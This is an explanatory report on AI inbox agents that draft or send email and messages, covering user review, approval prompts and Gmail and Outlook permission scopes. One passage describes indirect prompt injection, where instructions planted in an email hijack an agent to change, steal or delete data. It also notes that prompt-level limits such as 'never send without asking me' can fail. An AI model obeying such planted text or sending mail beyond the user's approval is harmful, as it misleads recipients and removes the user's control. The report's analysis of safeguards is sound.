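# Inbox agents that draft emails and messages for users to send

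## What an inbox agent does and why a person presses send

An inbox agent is software that uses a language model (an AI system that generates text from a prompt) to read a user's messages and draft or send replies. Some inbox agents come with the mailbox, as Google's Gemini tools do in Gmail. Others connect to an account the user already has. Fyxer, for example, drafts replies in Gmail and Outlook, and Anthropic's general assistant Claude can also work on a user's mail. In January 2026, according to Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, the company made Help Me Write, which drafts an email from a short instruction, free for all users. In November, Sood (2026) reported in *Google brings Gemini email summaries and writing tools to more Gmail users* that Google was extending the tool to many more work and school accounts.

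Many of these products stop at a draft and leave the person to send it, but that is changing. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude could write and send a Gmail reply by itself, and that users could control when it needs approval. TechRadar described a flood of responses, many from people worried about email being sent without anyone seeing it first. Blake Barnes, who heads Gmail, told Fortune (2026) that the service would gradually move from proposing actions for approval to giving users the option to have certain kinds of email sent automatically. *Google could soon let Gemini handle your Gmail inbox for you* (Gangwar and AssembleDebug, 2026) reports that text found in the Gmail app suggests an intermediate stage, in which Gemini carries out tasks but waits for confirmation before it sends anything.

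### From incoming message to sent reply

Suppose a client writes to a consultant on Monday, asking to move Thursday's meeting to the following week and to confirm that the price is still £4,800. The consultant quoted that price in the spring, but in September the consultant and the client's colleague agreed on £5,200 in a separate email thread.

Before an agent can help with this, the consultant must link it to the mail account. An assistant such as Claude reaches the account through a connector. During set-up, the consultant grants one or more scopes, which are named permissions such as reading mail or sending it.

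The process starts when the client's email arrives. If the app has registered for notifications of changes to the Gmail mailbox, Gmail notifies the app's server, usually within a few seconds, according to Google's *Push Notifications*. The notification contains only the account's address and a number that marks a point in the mailbox's history, so the app must then ask Gmail what has changed since the last point it knew of. Saving a draft also changes the mailbox, so a carelessly built app could trigger itself repeatedly. Google warns developers about such loops, and an app can avoid this one by watching only the inbox.

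The agent then has to work out whether the email needs a reply. Fyxer labels threads that contain signs such as deadlines or scheduling needs. The meeting in the client's email would be enough for a label. With a general assistant, the user can instead request a draft in a chat window. Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you* gives the example "Find the last email from Alex and draft a reply."

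Next the agent retrieves material for the answer. Fyxer uses the full thread, similar emails the user has answered before and other mail with the same people. If the email asks for a meeting and the user has connected a calendar, Fyxer adds free times and a scheduling link. Claude does similar work by calling tools, and Anthropic's *Gmail* includes tools for searching threads and opening a thread in its list. In the consultant's case, the calendar provides what the agent needs to answer the meeting request. The price is harder to get right because the spring quotation is in the thread with the client, but the September agreement is in a conversation with somebody else. A search on the client's name may miss the agreement.

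The language model writes a reply from the client's email, the retrieved material and what the agent has learned about the user's style. Barnes told Fortune (2026) that Gmail's version analyses past emails for the user's writing style, typical greetings and sign-offs. The consultant's reply might greet the client by first name, propose Tuesday at three and confirm that the price is still £4,800. It may sound just like the consultant, and the sentence about the price gives no sign that the figure is out of date.

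The agent saves this text as a draft, a complete unsent message with recipients and text that waits for the user to check and send it. (A suggestion is a phrase or short reply that goes into the message only if the user picks it.) Google's *Create and send draft emails* defines a Gmail draft as an unsent message with the label DRAFT. The app composes the whole email, including the client's address and the consultant's own address in the From line, and passes it to Gmail in encoded form. To put the reply in the existing thread, the app must also keep the subject line and fill in two headers that identify the earlier messages, according to Google's developer reference. To change a saved draft, the app must replace the entire message, including the recipients. The draft keeps its identifier, so the draft that the consultant opens at noon may contain different text from the one the agent saved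 at nine.

The user then checks the draft. Fyxer advises users to look at tone, accuracy, missing context, and names, dates or details. It also recommends making small edits rather than deleting and rewriting, because its system learns the user's voice faster that way. The consultant would compare Tuesday at three with the calendar and £4,800 with the latest agreement. The consultant should also check the recipients, which Fyxer's list does not mention, because a reply that copies in the client's colleague would show the old price to the person who had agreed to the new one.

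An agent that can send mail itself may first show an approval prompt, which asks the user to approve a particular action before it runs. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude asks for approval by default before it sends, replies to or forwards an email, except in a setting called Auto mode.

Finally the consultant presses send, which hands the message to the mail system for delivery. The sender cannot reliably recall it after that. Gmail deletes the draft and creates a new message with the label SENT. A phone or laptop that has not refreshed may still show the draft, and Fyxer warns that pressing send there too will send the reply twice.

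Gmail's servers then pass the message to the client's mail server by SMTP, the protocol that mail servers use among themselves. Under *RFC 5321* (Klensin, 2008), which specifies the protocol, the receiving server accepts responsibility for delivering or relaying the message when it answers "250 OK" to the message's contents. Earlier in the exchange, the sending server can abandon the message with a reset command, but SMTP has no command for withdrawing it afterwards.

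An app can also send a draft without a person's click. The Gmail API, which lets an app save drafts, also has a method for sending them. The app can supply new text in the same call, so the message sent can differ from the saved draft. Whether an account can let an app save drafts but not send them depends on the API's permission scopes.

### Why sending is the step that matters

The consultant can change the message until it is sent. Correcting a wrong price in a draft takes a few seconds once somebody notices it. After delivery, the consultant cannot change the client's copy. The client can forward it to her colleague, put £4,800 in a purchase order or clear her Tuesday afternoon. The consultant can send a correction, but the client will still have the first email, and the second has to explain why the price went up.

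The reply also goes out under the consultant's name and from the consultant's address, and an agent that has analysed past mail will sign off the way the consultant usually does. The client has no reason to think anyone else quoted the price. If it is wrong, she will take it up with the consultant, who may never have seen the sentence that stated it.

Gmail's Undo button can cancel an email only during a short wait before Gmail sends it. Leggett (2009), in *New in Labs*, introduced the feature for Google after an email went to the wrong Larry, and wrote that it "can't pull back an email that's already gone". Gmail held each message for five seconds, and if the browser crashed during that time, Gmail sent the message anyway. The default wait was still five seconds when Levine (2023), in *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*, explained how to lengthen it to 10, 20 or 30. After the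 wait, the user has no other way to recall the email, according to the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*.

Leggett's theory was that even five seconds would be enough to catch most regrettable emails. That is plausible for the slips the post describes, such as a forgotten attachment, which people often notice just as the message goes, but less so for errors in a draft written by someone else or by software. A consultant who has just read past the old price has little reason to spot it five seconds later. If the agent sends the email by itself, there may be nobody at the screen to notice a mistake.

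### The argument for leaving a draft

Since a sent message is so hard to take back, a cautious design puts a person in front of that step. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Nothing leaves until the person acts.
2. The person reads the draft.
3. A reader notices what is wrong.
4. Checking and correcting takes less effort than writing.

If all four hold, drafts save effort while the user keeps control of what goes out in their name.

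Fyxer tells users that its agent only drafts, so they are "always in control of what gets sent and when". This argument moves almost directly from the first premise to the conclusion. Users do control whether and when a message goes, because they can withhold any draft. Control over what the message says also depends on the premises about reading and noticing. A consultant who presses send without reading the draft has decided to send the email, but has not decided on the price it confirms.

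A person may be able to keep control of their correspondence without reading every draft closely. Managers have long signed letters that a secretary wrote, often after only a glance, and few people would say that they had lost control. They knew the secretary's work and which letters needed a second look. A consultant could come to know an agent in the same way, and skim its meeting times while checking every price. This seems reasonable, but it makes control depend on knowing where the agent goes wrong, which a new user does not know. Skimming also falls short of what Fyxer tells its users, that "you always review and approve".

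How much time a draft saves depends on what the user checks before sending it, though vendors emphasize speed. Fyxer's *Work with drafts* presents drafts as the fastest way to save time with the product. In May 2026, Google said draft replies in AI Inbox, a Gmail feature that picks out important messages and tasks, would let users "review and respond in seconds".

Suppose the consultant would need five minutes to answer the client unaided: one to check the calendar, three to find the current price and one to type. The agent saves the minute of typing, but it saves the other four only if the consultant accepts its date and price without checking them. A consultant who does that will catch the old price only by remembering the new one. Checking both takes four minutes, plus the time to read the draft, which leaves almost no saving. Most of the time saved on this email therefore comes from skipping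 the check that would have found the error.

A thank-you note has nothing in it to look up. A long explanation of something the user knows well may take ten minutes to type but only one to read, and the user will probably spot a mistake without consulting anything. The premises about noticing mistakes and saving effort can both hold for emails like these, though they may not both hold for a short reply that depends on one figure in an old thread.

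The argument also applies only to messages sent from the mailbox. By the time a draft exists, the agent has already read the thread and whatever else it retrieved. An agent with wide access can also act without creating a draft. For example, Anthropic lists tools for creating mail filters and marking threads as spam.

Any of the four premises can fail while the others hold, so each needs its own evidence. Mail permissions, product settings and records of messages that users did not intend to send help show whether the software can send anything without the person. Stricter permissions don't help a reader who misses the old price in a draft, however. Records of how often people send drafts and how much they change them help show whether they read them, but an unchanged draft is ambiguous because the user may have read it carefully and found nothing to correct. To find out whether readers notice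 errors, researchers need drafts with known errors. A test of the effort premise has to time the checking as well as the typing, and count the drafts that people throw away.

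## Suggesting, drafting and sending: what each hands over

Answering an email involves four decisions: whether to write, what to say, who should receive it and whether to send it. A person typing in a mail app makes all four, but software can take them over one at a time. Whether a product meets the first premise, that nothing is sent until the person acts, depends on which decisions the software has taken over.

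An agent that suggests text supplies only some of the words, while one that drafts writes the whole text and usually fills in the recipients. Some agents also send the message, with or without asking the user first.

| | Who starts the message | Who chooses the words | Who picks the recipients | Who dispatches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | User, sometimes after a nudge | Software offers, user picks | User | User |
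| Draft on request | User | Software, then user edits | User or software | User |
| Draft prepared in advance | Software, when an email arrives | Software, then user edits | Software, from the thread | User |
| Send with an approval prompt | User, or an instruction given earlier | Software | Software, user can check | Software, once the user approves |
| Send without a prompt | User, or an instruction given earlier | Software | Software | Software |

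A send that waits for approval is close to a draft, because neither message goes out until somebody clicks. In practice, though, a draft stays editable in the mailbox until the user has time for it, while an approval prompt interrupts the user and often allows only a yes or a no.

A more useful test than the label is whether the user could see the final wording and recipients when they last acted. If so, they had a chance to check the message, which the argument for drafts relies on, even if they didn't take it. Otherwise, they authorised a message without knowing exactly what would be sent and to whom.

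### Three cases that blur the lines

The first case is a suggested reply that goes out as soon as the user taps it. The user still controls both the wording and the sending, because they have read "Sure, I'll be there" on the button and their tap chooses and sends those words. But without a draft, they have no chance to check the reply before it goes out, and tapping the wrong button could accept an invitation they meant to decline. Gmail's Undo option, which lasts a few seconds, suits this kind of slip well.

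A draft scheduled to go out at 9 am unless somebody stops it is harder to classify as drafting or sending. If the consultant read the text the night before and set the time, the consultant sent it, with a delay. If the agent wrote the text at 7 am and set the time itself, the consultant's silence counts as consent, even though the consultant may not have seen the draft. Both messages stay in the mailbox, unsent and editable, until 9 am, but the agent's version still counts as sending because it goes out without the consultant doing anything.

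Cowork is Microsoft's agent for carrying out tasks across mail, calendar and files. When a user sets up a scheduled or recurring task, Cowork may ask for the necessary approvals so that the task can later run unattended, according to Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* (2026). The user then approves a kind of message before the agent has written any of its text.

Suppose the consultant has a client named Anna and types "reply to Anna" into a chat window. The consultant has started the message and named a recipient, but the agent still has to decide which Anna, which of her threads and whether to copy in her colleague, and it chooses every word. A drafting tool would stop at a draft, but Anthropic announced Claude's version with the words "Ask Claude to reply to a thread, and it drafts and sends the response." Claude asks for approval by default, so the consultant would normally have a chance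 to see the text. Schoon pointed out in *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval* that, with approval switched off, Claude can send the response "sight-unseen".

The consultant authorised a reply, since someone who tells a secretary to reply to Anna generally expects a reply to go out. But the consultant didn't approve what it said, and learns that it confirmed £4,800 only when Anna answers or when the consultant opens the sent folder.

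### From three stock replies to a whole draft

Google's Smart Reply was an early large-scale suggestion tool in Inbox, a mail app Google offered at the time. The paper *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) starts from the finding that, in several million pairs of emails and replies, about a quarter of the replies had 20 tokens (words or punctuation marks) or fewer. Replies that short are tedious to type on a phone and quick to read on a button.

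Before suggesting replies, Smart Reply used a small neural network to estimate how likely the user was to answer each incoming email from a phone. The estimate was based on the email's words and signals such as whether the user had answered that sender before. This step screened out newsletters, automatic updates, and emails that a short reply would not suit, such as those with open-ended questions or sensitive topics. Smart Reply offered suggestions for about 11% of messages.

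Google had prepared the possible replies in advance. It collected a few million of the most frequent sentences in users' mail, stripped of identifying details. People defined about 100 initial groups by intent, such as thanks, with three to five examples each. Software then spread these labels to sentences with similar wording, and human raters checked the results. Google did this because a model that learns from real mail also learns "your the best!" and "thanks hon!", which few users would want suggested as their replies.

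A second, larger network then scored candidates against the incoming email. For an email *o* and a reply made up of the words *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃ and so on, it estimated

P(*r* | *o*) = P(*r*₁ | *o*) × P(*r*₂ | *o*, *r*₁) × P(*r*₃ | *o*, *r*₁, *r*₂) × …

so that each word's probability depended on the email and on the words before it. Scoring millions of replies in full would have taken too long. The system instead built replies from left to right, kept the best 10 to 30 beginnings at each step, and dropped any that did not match a reply in the prepared set. A later design, in *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017), typically picked out about 100 high-scoring replies before narrowing them to three.

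The highest-scoring replies tended to be near-copies of each other. For "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", they were almost all ways of saying yes. Kannan and colleagues therefore marked down replies that would fit almost any email and allowed only one reply per intent. If the top two replies included a yes and none of the top three was a no, the system also searched again among negative replies only and put the best one in third place. The user then saw "Sure, I'll be there", "Yes, I can" and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow".

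Without that rule, users could have accepted the meeting with one tap but would have had to type to decline, so the model's bias toward positive replies would have put slight pressure on them to agree. Variety also made the suggestions more popular. When Google switched off the whole diversity step and showed the three top-scoring replies, the click-through rate fell by about 7.5% in relative terms.

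By 2016, Smart Reply assisted with 10% of all mobile replies in Inbox. Those replies include ones to emails for which the system had offered no suggestions, so the 10% cannot be compared with later figures for the share of offered drafts that people used.

Google's next tool, Smart Compose, moved suggestions into the sentence the user was typing. *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that predicts the next words from the text so far, the subject, the previous email, the date and time, and the user's locale. Each keystroke can trigger a new prediction, and Google required nine in ten to arrive within 60 milliseconds so that typing would not feel slow. The system shows only its best completion, and only if a confidence score passes a threshold. The score is the completion's log probability, adjusted for length so that it doesn't favor shorter ones. In 2019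 the tool was saving users more than a billion characters of typing a week.

Chen and colleagues also measured how often a prediction matched what the person had written. The four models whose results they broke down by length got the first word right about 85% of the time. For five-word predictions, the match rate was between 32% and 44%. These figures suggest that predictions soon differ from the user's own wording as they get longer, even when the user has typed the beginning. A prediction that doesn't match may still be a good way to finish the sentence, and language models have improved a lot since then.

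Both tools were also limited in what they could write about. Smart Reply offered only sentences that many people had already used, and Google replaced rare words, personal names and phone numbers with placeholders in the training data for both tools. Both were therefore very unlikely to suggest telling Anna that the price was still £4,800. They could propose the wrong answer or a clumsy phrase, but a user could notice that by reading a few words, without looking anything up.

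Tools that write a whole email from an instruction removed that limit. For Help Me Write, Google gives the example "Draft a professional follow-up and thank-you for the interview." The user gives a purpose and almost no content, so the model has to find the details, invent them or keep the email vague. Microsoft's counterpart, Copilot in Outlook, handles this gap partly by asking the user questions. According to Vargas (2026), in *Copilot in Outlook*, it writes in the compose window, asks about goal, audience and tone, and revises the text as the user answers.

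*Content-Driven Local Response* (2025), a paper on AI help with mobile email, summarises an experiment in which Fu and colleagues compared sentence suggestions with whole-email suggestions. With whole-email suggestions, users became editors and finished faster. With sentence suggestions, they felt a greater sense of agency and wrote more original content. The 2025 paper's own design offers sentence suggestions first, then an optional pass over the whole email. The user therefore decides what the email should say before the software polishes it, whereas a one-line prompt leaves most of that decision to the software.

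Some tools draft replies without waiting for a prompt. Fyxer prepares drafts as emails come in. Since 25 August 2026, ChatGPT Plus and Pro users have been able to set up something similar by writing an instruction once, as a scheduled task that runs whenever a new Gmail message arrives, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026). OpenAI's example for Slack, the workplace chat service, is a task that drafts next steps after a client shares feedback. On 29 September, OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that keep working between conversations. Users give a dot a goal, connect the apps it needs and define what it may do on its own, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

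A draft prepared in advance takes more work to check than one the user prompted. Someone who typed a prompt knows what the email is meant to achieve and can compare the draft with that. But a user who finds a finished reply in the mailbox still has to work out whether they would have answered, and what they would have said, while looking at an answer they didn't write.

### The move to sending in 2026

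OpenAI's products went from drafting to sending within about three months. On 13 March 2026, the company added write actions for Google and Microsoft apps, which change something in a connected account instead of only reading it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026), the release notes for its Business plan, gives drafting email in Outlook as an example. The actions were off in each workspace until an administrator enabled them.

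ChatGPT gained the ability to send email on 8 April, in a little-noticed change that let it send plain-text messages from, or on behalf of, a shared Outlook mailbox, such as one a whole team answers. The better-known change came on 8 June, when OpenAI let paying users of the web version send from a connected Gmail or Outlook account without leaving the chat.

OpenAI described the June feature as a draft that the user can choose to send. In TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, Graham Barlow reports that ChatGPT explained what it was about to do and offered two buttons, Allow and Deny. The exact email was behind a third control, Details, which Barlow opened to read the text before allowing the send. A user in a hurry could have pressed Allow after reading only the description. The email was available to check, as the argument for drafts requires,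 but the user had to open it, whereas an ordinary compose window already shows the text. Barlow also found that ChatGPT could not attach files, and that Gemini would not send an email at all when asked.

Claude followed on 18 August, the date on a copy of Anthropic's post at traeai (2026). According to an older Anthropic help page, *Using the Gmail and Google Calendar Integrations*, the integrations did not support creating or modifying emails. Android Authority (2026) reported that Claude could previously summarise messages and point out action items but not respond to them. Anthropic now lists separate tools for creating a draft, replying, forwarding and sending a new message. So drafting and sending are still separate operations in the software, though a single request such as "reply to Anna" can cover both.

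Google has moved more slowly with Gmail. On 7 October Gangwar and AssembleDebug published labels they had found in version 2026.09.28 of the Gmail app for tasks that Gemini would carry out in AI Inbox. A "Start with Gemini" button would start a task, which would then show a status such as "In progress", "Needs your input" or "Ready for review". Some items would offer "Draft Reply". They conclude that Gemini will ask before it sends. That is a reasonable reading of "Ready for review", but none of the labels they list mentions sending, and Google may change the feature or never release it.

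In its other step that autumn, Google (2026) began on 10 November to make the non-personalised version of its drafting tool, Help Me Write, available by default to all Workspace users aged 18 and over. The rollout could take up to 15 days to reach each user. Workspace is Google's suite for organisations, so the change gave the tool to many employees and students who had never looked for one. Users and administrators can turn it off. It still writes only when a user prompts it, and it leaves the email for that user to send. The new default therefore widened access to drafting without changing who makes any of the four decisions.

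### What Copilot drafts and what it sends

Microsoft uses the Copilot name for several tools that work on the same Outlook mailbox, so whether "Copilot" sends email depends on which one a person has open.

In Outlook, Copilot mainly drafts. The version Vargas announced on 9 March 2026 writes directly in the compose window, and the user sends from there. On 27 April Microsoft added tools that look across the whole inbox. *Copilot in Outlook* (Sareen, 2026) introduced them by describing Outlook as the place "where Copilot works for you". In an example from IT Brief New Zealand, a user asks Copilot to find conversations in which the other person has not replied for a day, put the most important first and write follow-up emails. A Microsoft notice describes the output as draft emails, inbox rules and other sorting, and excludes users in the EU from the preview. In practice, the April tools took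 over much of the decision about whom to write to, while the user still sent the emails.

In Microsoft's guide to sorting mail, Copilot can likewise flag, archive, move, delete and categorise emails on command, but the guide doesn't list sending. A newer entry point in classic Outlook offers one-click suggestions, which Microsoft (2026) says can draft responses. Picking one of these hands over much more than picking a Smart Reply, because the user clicks before there are any words to choose between.

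Outlook has one narrow form of automatic reply. Users can tell Copilot to accept, decline or follow meeting invitations according to rules they state once, and Vargas suggests the prompt "Always accept meetings from my manager if I am free". An acceptance contains no prose, but it commits the user to attend, and Copilot sends it without the user seeing the invitation first. The small set of possible answers makes this easier to trust than an automatic email, though a wrong acceptance can still take up someone's afternoon.

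On desktop, Copilot Chat, the separate chat window, lets the user send an email without opening Outlook. When Copilot detects that the user wants to write an email, it opens an Outlook compose form in the chat, where the user can edit the text and the recipients and then press send. Microsoft (2026) scheduled the worldwide desktop rollout from early May to early June and switched the feature on by default for eligible users. On phones, Copilot Chat shows the draft and the user opens Outlook to edit and send it, according to a notice Microsoft (2026) published in August. In both versions the user sends the message. The desktop form also shows the full text and the address line, so it works like a draft in Outlook even though it appears in the chat.

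Cowork can compose, reply to, forward and send email, according to Microsoft's *Application card*. Before sending, it shows a preview with a Send button, and Microsoft tells users to verify the recipients and content there. Microsoft's documentation also describes ways to approve sending less often than once per message. Microsoft's preview documentation says people can open Cowork from within Outlook, so the same mailbox window can hold both Cowork, which sends, and the Copilot in the compose window, which only drafts.

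### Messages in chat apps

A separate draft stage is less useful in chat than in email. A typical chat message is a line or two, so an approval prompt can show all of it, and saving a draft adds little. Conversations also move faster. An email reply drafted at nine will usually still make sense at noon, but people in a group chat may have settled the question within five minutes. A saved draft is often useless by the time the user sees it, which gives both users and vendors a reason to let the agent reply immediately.

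The closest parallel to an email agent is the Apple Messages plugin that OpenAI released on 20 August 2026. On Macs with Apple chips, it lets the ChatGPT desktop app search a person's iMessage, SMS and RCS conversations (the last two are the phone networks' older and newer text standards) and prepare or send messages. OpenAI says that ChatGPT asks the user by default to approve both the message and the recipients. Checking the recipients matters because users can't tell from the text alone whether a message is going to the wrong person. They can judge "Running late, start without me" in a second, but the same words could go to a spouse, a client or a group of forty.

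In workplace chat, some agents write on their own behalf, not a user's. Since 28 May, ChatGPT agents that a company has added to Slack have been able to answer relevant follow-up messages in a thread after being mentioned once. According to OpenAI, the agent's creator can choose this or have it reply only when mentioned. No colleague reviews each answer, so by the four decisions this is sending. People in the thread have called on an agent and can treat its answer accordingly, whereas with an inbox agent, Anna takes an email from the consultant's address to be the consultant's own. Cowork can post on the user's behalf in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat, but first shows a preview with a Post button.

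ChatGPT returned to WhatsApp in the European Economic Area on 13 July as a contact that people message with questions, much as they would use the ChatGPT app. This does not make it an inbox agent, because OpenAI's announcement does not include answering a user's friends. The company set a similar limit on 28 October, when it let some subscribers exchange texts with their dots. A dot can text only its owner, so a badly worded text can confuse the owner but cannot reach anyone else. OpenAI also says the dot has no access to the owner's other text conversations.

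An agent can also use a messaging service through a browser, without a dedicated connection to it. Since 25 August, ChatGPT's browser has been able to work on some websites after the user signs in, and one of OpenAI's suggested tasks is to find profiles of people who fit a job description and are open to work. LinkedIn is an obvious place for such a search, although OpenAI does not name it, and a recruiter would naturally want to message the people found. OpenAI promises that ChatGPT will ask for confirmation before consequential actions, such as completing a reservation or a payment. It does not say whether a short message to a stranger counts as consequential, so ChatGPT may send one without the recruiter's approval.

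## Whether a mail account can allow drafts and forbid sending

When a product only writes drafts or waits for approval before sending, the limit is usually in the vendor's own software, where a bug or an update could remove it. The mail service can set a firmer limit because it can reject an app's requests. Microsoft's service lets an account allow drafts and forbid sending. Gmail doesn't offer this, because every permission scope that Google lists for managing drafts also covers sending.

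### How a permission limits an app

When the consultant connects a drafting assistant, the mail service shows a consent screen listing the scopes the app has requested. Once the consultant or an administrator agrees, the service issues an access token, a string of characters that represents that consent. The app attaches the token to each request. Google's *Create and send email messages* shows this in its sample code for saving a draft. The service carries out a request only if one of the token's scopes covers it. Microsoft also requires consent before Graph, the interface apps use to reach Outlook mail, authorises a request.

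A Google access token expires after an hour, according to Google's *Configure the Gmail MCP server*. An app with offline access also gets a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens while the user is away. An agent that prepares drafts overnight needs a refresh token. The new access tokens grant no permissions beyond those the user originally agreed to, so the app needs the user's consent again for wider access.

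The mail service checks the token's permissions on its own servers, after the model produces a request. If an assistant's token allows only reading, the service will refuse to send an email, even if the model produces a request to email a client a price and the app passes it on. The service would also refuse a request to send that came from a bug in the vendor's software or from a thief who had stolen the token.

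An instruction such as "never send without asking me", by contrast, goes into the model's prompt along with the emails, and the model takes all of that text into account when it picks its next action. It will usually comply, but nothing stops it from sending when it doesn't. A stranger can also plant conflicting instructions in an email, an attack called indirect prompt injection. Google warns that hidden instructions can hijack a session and let an attacker change, steal or delete data, and it advises against having an AI application process emails from unverified sources. That advice is hard to follow with an inbox agent, which has to read whatever arrives.

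However, scopes allow or forbid a whole kind of action, so a token that permits sending also permits sending an email that quotes the wrong price.

### Gmail puts drafting and sending in one scope

Google publishes a list of Gmail scopes with a short description of each. These are the ones that matter most for an inbox agent:

| Scope | What it lets an app do | Save drafts | Send | Google's class |
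|---|---|---|---|---|
| gmail.readonly | View messages and settings | No | No | Restricted |
| gmail.compose | Manage drafts and send emails | Yes | Yes | Restricted |
| gmail.modify | Read, compose and send, but not permanently delete mail at once | Yes | Yes | Restricted |
| mail.google.com | All of the above, plus immediate permanent deletion | Yes | Yes | Restricted |
| gmail.send | Send emails | No | Yes | Sensitive |
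| gmail.insert | Add emails to the mailbox | Unclear | No | Restricted |
| gmail.addons.current.action.compose | Manage drafts and send while the user interacts with an add-on | Yes | Yes | Non-sensitive |

An app that manages drafts in Gmail therefore also gets permission to send them, even if its developer doesn't need it. This includes apps that use the create_draft tool Google built for AI agents. According to Google's *MCP Tools Reference*, the tool accepts a token with gmail.compose, gmail.modify or full access, and all three allow sending.

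Gmail's permissions for the older mail protocols don't separate drafting from sending. Google's *Restricted Scopes* places IMAP, SMTP and POP3 together under mail.google.com, the widest scope. In principle, an account could allow IMAP and refuse SMTP, since a mail program can save a draft through IMAP, a protocol for reading and filing mail, and needs SMTP only to send it.

The table lists gmail.insert as "unclear" because of a March 2015 change, recorded in Google's *Gmail API release notes*, that lets apps apply the DRAFT label to messages they insert. An app with only gmail.insert might therefore be able to put a draft in the mailbox without being able to send it. However, create_draft does not accept this scope, and the scope's description doesn't suggest that the app could later edit or delete the draft.

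The add-on scope lets an add-on, a small app that runs inside Gmail, draft and send emails only while the user is interacting with it. This prevents the add-on from sending emails while the user is away, but also from preparing drafts during that time.

A Gmail user who wants a firm limit can grant the assistant only gmail.readonly. The assistant can then read the thread and show a reply in its own window, and the user copies the text into Gmail. But the user no longer gets a finished draft waiting in the right thread, which is much of what these products offer.

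### Why the drafting scope gets the heavier review

An app that can only send mail faces a lighter Google review than one that manages drafts, so the strictness of the review does not reflect the power to send. Google classes the gmail.send scope as "sensitive", meaning that it gives access to specific user data and requires extra verification. It classes gmail.compose as "restricted", a category for wide access to user data with its own verification process. A developer that stores restricted data on servers, or transmits it, must also go through a security assessment.

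The definitions concern how much of the user's data an app can reach, which suggests why managing drafts requires a heavier review than gmail.send. The gmail.send permission doesn't let an app read messages, but an app that manages drafts can read those drafts, and a draft reply often quotes the whole thread. This ordering makes sense for protecting privacy, but it does little to prevent unintended sends, because an app that passes the heavier review can also send mail.

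The difference in review has little practical effect for most inbox agents, because they need to read mail before they can answer it, and gmail.readonly is restricted too.

Google has split Gmail scopes before. In 2015 it added separate scopes for labels and for inserting messages, partly for apps that did not need full access to a mailbox. The following year it added a scope that lets apps read an email's headers but not its body. A scope for drafts alone would be a similar change.

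### Outlook makes sending a separate permission

In Microsoft Graph, an app needs the Mail.ReadWrite permission to create a draft and a separate permission, Mail.Send, to send mail. An app with Mail.ReadWrite but not Mail.Send can therefore write and edit drafts but cannot send them. Mail.ReadWrite.Shared, the version that includes shared mailboxes, lets an app create, read, update and delete mail, and Microsoft's description of it ends "Does not include permission to send mail."

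The permission is still very broad, since the app can also read and delete everything in the mailbox. In *Mail.Write permission granularity*, a developer posting as poiuytrez (2021) called it "way too large" for an app that only creates messages and asked Microsoft for one that covers writing alone. Microsoft's separation of drafting from sending protects people who might receive an unintended email more than it protects the mailbox.

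The limit also depends on whose token the app holds. An app may act for one signed-in user, or it may hold its own token that an administrator has approved. An app whose own token includes Mail.Send can send as any user, according to Microsoft's *Send Outlook messages from another user*. A company that installs one drafting agent for all its staff has even more reason to withhold that permission.

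#### The rule for mail that is no longer a draft

So far, Mail.ReadWrite has also let an app rewrite emails that someone has already sent or received. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Limits App Access to Sensitive Message Properties* demonstrates this with a short script that replaces the subject and body of the latest email in the sent folder and adds a name to the CC line. The added person receives nothing, because the email has already been delivered, but anyone who later opens the altered copy would assume that this person had seen it.

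From 31 December 2026, Microsoft will block apps from changing the subject, body or recipients of a non-draft message unless they have one of the new Mail-Advanced permissions, which require an administrator's consent (*Upcoming Breaking Changes to Modifying Sensitive Email Properties via Graph API*, 2026). Mail.ReadWrite will still be enough to edit drafts and to update properties such as read status and flags.

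Thomas Mechelke, a Microsoft manager, said in a reply under the post that the Mail-Advanced permissions include everything Mail.ReadWrite can do. He advised developers to use them only where they need to change non-draft messages, partly because requesting them flags code that deserves careful review. The new permissions don't allow sending either, and the description of Mail-Advanced.ReadWrite contains the same sentence excluding it.

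The rule matters for drafts because it protects the emails the user checks them against. The consultant would check the price in a reply against the client's email and the September thread, and would look in the sent folder to find out later what was sent. Until the end of December, a faulty agent with Mail.ReadWrite could alter any of these emails. After that, it could still delete them, but a missing email is easier to notice than a changed figure.

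#### When an administrator has to agree

By default, a user can grant an app Mail.ReadWrite for their own mailbox without an administrator. But in late 2025, Microsoft began requiring administrator consent for third-party apps that access mail through Graph or older routes such as IMAP, a change described in its *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs* (2025). The requirement applies to the many organisations that use the consent policy Microsoft manages. Some email clients are exempt, and people who had already approved an app can keep using it.

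However, an administrator in these organisations must approve any new or broader permissions an app requests. The vendor of a drafting app with Mail.ReadWrite would therefore need approval for Mail.Send before adding sending. The vendor of a Gmail app that already has gmail.compose can add sending without requesting a new scope.

The protection that administrator consent provides depends on how carefully the administrator grants it. One reader of the Office 365 for IT Pros article expected vendors to respond to the December rule by telling customers to grant consent for everything and everyone.

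### Token, tool list or product settings

If the token allows sending, a vendor can still limit the agent to drafting by giving it no tool for sending, or by adding a setting that turns off sending. These limits are weaker than one in the token. Leaving out the tool works only while the agent has no other way to use the token, and developers can add tools later. A setting works only if the vendor's software applies it correctly and nobody changes it.

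#### Google's Gmail server for AI agents

For most of 2026, Google's public Gmail server for AI agents let them draft emails but gave them no tool for sending. The server uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that gives a model a list of named tools and passes its choices to the service that carries them out. Google released the server as a developer preview on 22 April. In June, Google's *MCP Reference* listed ten tools, including create_draft, none of which could send email.

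A model that worked only through this server could not send email, because the server had no tool for sending. But in August, Google was telling developers to request the gmail.readonly and gmail.compose permissions for the server, and gmail.compose allows sending as well as drafting. An app could therefore have used the same token to send email through the ordinary Gmail API. An agent that could run its own code could have done the same if it had obtained the token.

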